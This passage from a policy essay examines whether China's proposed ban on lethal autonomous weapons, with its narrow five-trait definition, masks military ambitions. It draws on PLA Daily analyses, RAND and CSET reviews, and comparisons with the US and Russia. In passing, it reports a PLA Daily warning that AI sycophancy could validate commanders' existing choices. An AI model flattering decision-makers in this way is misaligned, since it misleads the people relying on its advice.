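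The two militaries are also meeting, but apparently not about AI. According to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026), the defense ministry confirmed that a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss safety at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). Neither account mentions AI, though both are short and the officers may have raised the subject in private. Still, there is no public evidence that the PLA has agreed to the kind of talks the Pentagon sought.

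Presidential agreements have not always brought the two defense establishments closer. Days after Xi and Biden affirmed human control over nuclear decisions in November 2024, China's defense minister declined a meeting with the US (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*).

### Legal warfare and the question of motive

The critics' boldest claim is that China uses arms-control proposals to restrain its rivals. The claim draws on the PLA's concept of legal warfare (法律战), which treats law as another way to gain an advantage over an enemy. In Kania's account, the PLA seeks to seize "legal principle superiority" and to use "restriction through law" to delegitimize its adversary. A military with this approach would look for rules that restrict its rivals more than itself.

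The strategy would take advantage of differences in public opinion on autonomous weapons. China sides with campaigners against "killer robots" by endorsing a ban. The United States and other democracies that reject the ban then face criticism at home, and may slow or limit their own programs. China's leaders face less such pressure, and their narrow definition protects the PLA in any case. Kania raised this in 2018 as a possibility "worth considering" and did not claim to have shown it was China's aim.

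Kania saw a precedent in cyberspace, where China had denounced American "cyber hegemonism" while building its own offensive cyber forces. In 2017 it reportedly rejected the final report of a UN expert group on information security, which helped to end that process. But Kania also cited research by the political scientist Iain Johnston showing that China since Mao has sometimes joined arms-control treaties that constrained it. A general PLA concept is not enough to show which pattern the LAWS proposals follow.

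China's recent conduct fits poorly with the theory that its proposals are meant to put democracies under pressure. When the United States voted against the General Assembly's call for negotiations in October 2026, China had an ideal opportunity to embarrass Washington by voting for it. China abstained, which makes much more sense if it wanted to keep its own options open. There is also little sign that such pressure works, since the United States openly resisted binding rules at the Review Conference.

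This theory is also in tension with Allen's account. If the foreign ministry has so little authority to speak for the PLA, it is less obvious that its diplomats would write a definition to suit the PLA's weapons programs. The ministry may have consulted the PLA privately, but none of these critics offers direct evidence of it. Reputation is a simpler motive. *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Takshashila Institution, interprets the 2021 position paper as an attempt to make China look like a responsible power. China could want that without having a particular plan to weaken anyone else.

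*Silver Tongued* (Ellis, 2026), a master's thesis at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, tries to establish China's intent from its own words. Ellis went line by line through 15 Chinese documents aimed at international audiences and 16 aimed at domestic ones, labeling passages by theme to compare the two sets. The themes included legal commitments, human control, harm to humanity and arms races. Ellis concludes that China tailors its language to each audience as "an intentional hedging strategy", which lets it appear committed to international rules while remaining free to govern autonomous weapons as it likes at home.

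This method works well for finding differences between the two sets of documents, but it cannot show why they differ. Diplomats writing for the UN and officers writing for PLA Daily would probably stress different things even without coordinating. To show intent, a researcher would need evidence such as drafting records, internal instructions or a pattern of China changing its definition to accommodate a new weapon. Thirty-one documents are also a small sample of what Chinese institutions have published on the subject.

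Perhaps the best evidence of intent is that China has kept the five-trait test for so long. Kania pointed out the loophole in 2018, and Mako finds that China still required all five traits in its contributions to the GGE in 2025. If the wording was an oversight, China had seven years to correct it. Its diplomats are evidently content with a ban that exempts so much, whether or not they first drafted it with the PLA in mind.

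## The case that the gap is smaller or less deliberate than it looks

China could propose a narrow ban without intending to use every weapon the ban would leave legal. Some analysts think the PLA has its own reasons for keeping people in charge of its weapons, which would make China's talk of human control at least partly sincere. Others see the proposal as a product of competing interests in Beijing, or as normal behavior for a great power with weapons programs to protect.

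### Why the PLA might want human control

The PLA regularly repeats the principle of human control to its own troops, which it would have little reason to do if the message were only for foreigners. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the full text of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. Among the roughly 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control, Lim used combinations of keywords and nearby phrases to count articles that explicitly left the final decision, or the responsibility for it, to a human commander, typically with phrases such as "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop".

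Lim counted 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase. Over the same period, articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems grew 2.6-fold, from 967 to 2,513. Had the assertions grown at that rate, there would have been about 117 in 2025, so roughly two-thirds of the increase comes from PLA Daily writing more about AI in general. The rest reflects a modest change in emphasis. The share of AI articles asserting the commander's authority rose from 4.7 to 6.1 percent. Even that may overstate the change, because articles linking AI to command, where such assertions would be expected, roughly tripled. Lim is right that PLA Daily has kept asserting the commander's authority despite its enthusiasm for AI, but the figures do not show that it has become much more insistent.

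PLA Daily belongs to the Central Military Commission and prints nothing without authorization. Lim therefore treats the newspaper's consistent support for human control as evidence of what the PLA has committed itself to, not of what its officers believe. According to Mako's article for the Lieber Institute, China's delegates in Geneva are just as consistent in saying that autonomous weapons must stay under human control to be lawful. China's foreign and domestic messages share this principle, whatever their other differences.

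A keyword count cannot show how much control the commander keeps. Sheng, Liang and Song's proposal for "micro decision centers" would probably have counted as an affirmation, because it leaves final decisions to people. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) describes how limited final authority can be in air defense systems, which have had automated targeting functions for decades. Operators often have only a short time to veto a target, and they may not understand how the system selected it. A PLA Daily article, which the South China Morning Post reported on in 2026, warned of a related danger, that AI sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, could validate choices commanders had already made.

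The PLA's commitment is easier to believe if it has practical reasons, and Chinese experts have given several. In the CSET review, Bresnick concentrated on 59 of the 130 journal articles, all published between 2020 and 2022, that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, and engineers and researchers in the defense industry wrote 16. The experts were concerned about the PLA's ability to manage battlefield data, build high-end sensors, keep its networks secure and communicate during intense fighting. They also thought its testing of new systems was too weak. Many worried that untrustworthy AI might kill civilians, fire on friendly forces or escalate a conflict.

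Bresnick had to infer some of these worries, because openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career. The review therefore treats recommendations for improvement as signs of a current weakness, which is reasonable but may mistake some routine proposals for complaints.

Bresnick's second review, *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (2024), covers more than 50 Chinese academic articles, mostly by authors with ties to the PLA or the defense industry. Almost all of those that discussed escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control, because combat would speed up, machines might make decisions people used to make, and a malfunction could push a conventional clash toward nuclear war. PLA theorists have traditionally held that China can manage a crisis and even benefit from it. A weapon that escalates by itself would undermine that strategy, which gives the PLA a self-interested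 reason to restrain it. However, Bresnick cautioned that the articles are not official guidance, and saw no sign that Beijing was about to change its approach to crises.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a more recent study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) for the American research organization RAND, found much less concern about escalation. It reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025, mainly from 16 academic journals that PLA institutions publish or PLA researchers often write for. Most of the research concerned the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and a smaller part concerned logistics. The PLA authors worried about scarce data, officers who do not understand AI, hidden backdoors and AI systems that make things up, but they wrote little about escalation or about AI escaping human control.

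This does not necessarily mean that the PLA stopped worrying after 2022. The 16 journals include titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, where engineers write about guiding missiles and planning drone routes. Bresnick, by contrast, searched a general database and included papers on ethics and strategic stability. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the PLA may keep sensitive discussions classified or leave them to civilian researchers.

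The RAND study offers mixed evidence on human control. It found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up decisions or coordinate swarms, and no sign of such systems in ordinary units. That makes the gap between China's diplomacy and its forces smaller for now. But Wang and colleagues think the PLA's research on swarms suggests it expects to need drones that can coordinate without continuous human oversight. They also cite a January 2026 state television program about tests in which one operator could control more than 200 drones. The reported missions were reconnaissance. If such a swarm were armed, the operator could supervise it but could hardly examine every target.

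Worries about unreliable AI may also fade as the technology improves, and it has improved a great deal since the articles in Bresnick's first review appeared. In *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, Metcalf (2022) expected the PLA to adopt autonomous weapons once it found a satisfactory way to control them.

The Communist Party's authority over the PLA could be a more lasting reason for human control. Metcalf argues that the Party's demand for absolute control is hard to reconcile with a weapon that acts on its own, since at some point the operator has to hand control to software. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues, 2026) found that some PLA researchers favor "mission command", in which subordinates decide how to carry out a superior's intent. This conflicts with Beijing's preference for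 centralized political control. The Party's wariness of giving officers too much freedom may well extend to software.

Outsiders have mostly inferred this motive, and there is so far little direct evidence that the PLA reasons this way. None of the PLA writings on AI ethics that Metcalf examined mentioned the Party's interests. In PLA Daily, Lim found that arguments about command and the battlefield outnumbered those about Party control by well over 20 to 1. The newspaper usually argues that only a human commander can bear responsibility for war. Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles devoted to making military AI "politically reliable". However, PLA authors may consider the Party's role too obvious to mention, and Lim points out that operational arguments can serve political purposes.

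Party control could also push Xi toward AI. On 24 January 2026, the defense ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. By August, when Lim wrote, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector, remained of the Commission's seven members. Lim suggests that Xi may be betting on AI to make up for commanders he has removed or does not trust. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul had similarly raised the possibility in Foreign Affairs that China's leaders might use AI to support a weak officer corps. Lim found almost no support for this idea in PLA Daily, so Xi would be acting against the military's published position.

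Lim doubts that the bet would succeed. Officers who fear a purge may exaggerate their units' readiness, and AI tools that rely on their reports would then give bad advice. But this problem mainly affects software for planning and staff work. Lim says that targeting systems, which are the closest to autonomous weapons, are far less vulnerable because they rely largely on sensor data.

If the PLA intends to keep people in charge, a treaty requiring human control should barely constrain China. Yet in 2022 China proposed letting each state set its own rules for "acceptable" weapons. One explanation is that governments often avoid committing by treaty to what they already do, especially when they cannot check whether their rivals are complying. China may also want to remain free to change its policy.

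### Whether there is a single plan

Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, trace China's ambivalence to competing practices in the economy, science and technology, defense and diplomacy. People in these areas develop different ideas of how much autonomy machines should have, and so pull China's position on LAWS in different directions. The gap could therefore have emerged without anyone designing it, though the critics tend to treat China as a single actor that says one thing and does another.

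Bode and colleagues cite national plans such as Made in China 2025 and the 2017 AI development plan, which encouraged research that also moves the military toward greater autonomy. They also cite principles and standards China issued in 2019 and 2020, which were intended to address the ethical problems of AI and keep it under human control. It was unclear in 2023 whether these civilian restraints would carry over to the military.

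There has been disagreement within the PLA as well. Metcalf describes a 2021 column in PLA Daily in which two authors, Liang and Hong, debated whether unmanned systems would take the leading role in future wars. Liang expected machines to do nearly all the fighting, with very few human casualties. Hong replied that people must keep the "right to fire", and pointed to the civilians whom American drones had killed. The column did not choose a side and encouraged readers to work on the open questions. The PLA probably would not have printed such a debate if it had already settled on a policy it wanted its troops to follow.

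*China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) maps the wider debate in official, military and academic sources. It concludes that Chinese authors take the ethics of military AI seriously but base their arguments on national sovereignty more than on universal principles. It also identifies Party-led human control as a defining principle of the debate. This differs from Lim's finding that PLA Daily seldom defends human command in Party terms, perhaps because Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson looked beyond military sources.

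The emphasis on sovereignty helps explain China's diplomatic papers. In 2021, the foreign ministry asked countries to follow "national or regional ethical norms" when developing and using weapons. An official who thinks each country should set its own military ethics can sincerely support human control and still object to foreigners defining it. But that sincerity would be of little use to other governments, because they would have no common standard for judging China's conduct.

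Both studies agree with the critics on important points. Qiao-Franco and Bode say that China promotes a narrow understanding of LAWS to separate them from uses of AI it considers "beneficial". This is close to Kania's complaint about the loophole, though she put more weight on what it lets the PLA build. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson find that China uses ambiguity strategically to balance international cooperation with national security. Kania made a similar observation in Lawfare in 2018, describing an "apparent preference for optionality" in China's position. Bode and colleagues also think a ban could help China keep its adversaries in check.

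Diplomats who cannot get the military and the technology ministries to agree may settle on ambiguous wording that lets each carry on, and leaders may then find that the wording serves them well abroad. Their use of the ambiguity would be strategic, but it would not require a plan to deceive.

China's record partly fits this account. Its proposals have changed several times since 2016, as one would expect if competing institutions were shaping the policy. But the five traits have remained since 2018, and Xi has authority over both the PLA and the foreign ministry. Competing interests may explain how China arrived at the five-trait test, but they explain less convincingly why it has kept it.

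### How the United States and Russia protect their programs

In a 2020 Brookings study, Kania wrote that the major militaries were unwilling to accept serious constraints on developing autonomous weapons because the weapons might give them an advantage. Bode and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing China, Russia and the United States in the GGE up to early 2023.

Russia opposed any new rules. Its delegates called the discussion premature, said that existing law was sufficient, and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. They tried to keep existing automated weapons out of the talks, even though they cited experience with such weapons as evidence that autonomy improves precision. In 2022 Russia also delayed the talks with procedural disputes.

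China's call for "appropriate" human involvement is flexible in much the same way as the US position. The United States called for "appropriate" levels of human judgment over the use of force, and in a 2018 working paper it described "appropriate" as "a flexible term". It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians and that states should encourage such innovation "rather than trying to stigmatize or ban" it. It presented Phalanx and Aegis, air defense systems already in service, as models of how people and machines should work together.

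All three governments therefore took positions that protected their own weapons programs. This weakens the claim that China's proposals are a form of legal warfare, since ordinary self-interest would produce much the same ones. China may also see itself as the weaker competitor, which would give it a reason to ask its rivals for restraint while it keeps building its own military AI. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng 2025) found considerable admiration in China for American leadership in AI, and more interest in catching up than in overtaking.

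China compares less favorably on openness. In 2012, the Pentagon published Directive 3000.09, a policy on autonomy in its own weapons. The directive required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it created a process for reviewing autonomous weapons, though it did not prohibit them. Bode and colleagues found no public Chinese law or other measure that banned the development of autonomous weapons, and Metcalf found no public PLA policy on the ethics of military AI. The PLA may have equivalent secret rules, but outsiders could at least read the American directive and ask whether a particular weapon complied with it.

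The directive still left the Pentagon free to develop autonomous weapons, so it is better evidence of American transparency than of restraint. China was also less obstructive than the United States or Russia at the General Assembly and the Review Conference in 2026.

Critics can accept all of this and still keep their main objection. Similar behavior by the United States and Russia helps explain why China protects its weapons programs, but it does not widen the five-trait ban. The United States and Russia also openly oppose a binding ban at the Geneva talks, so their programs are consistent with their stated positions. China, however, has supported a binding protocol since 2016, which gives other states good reason to ask which weapons its version would stop.
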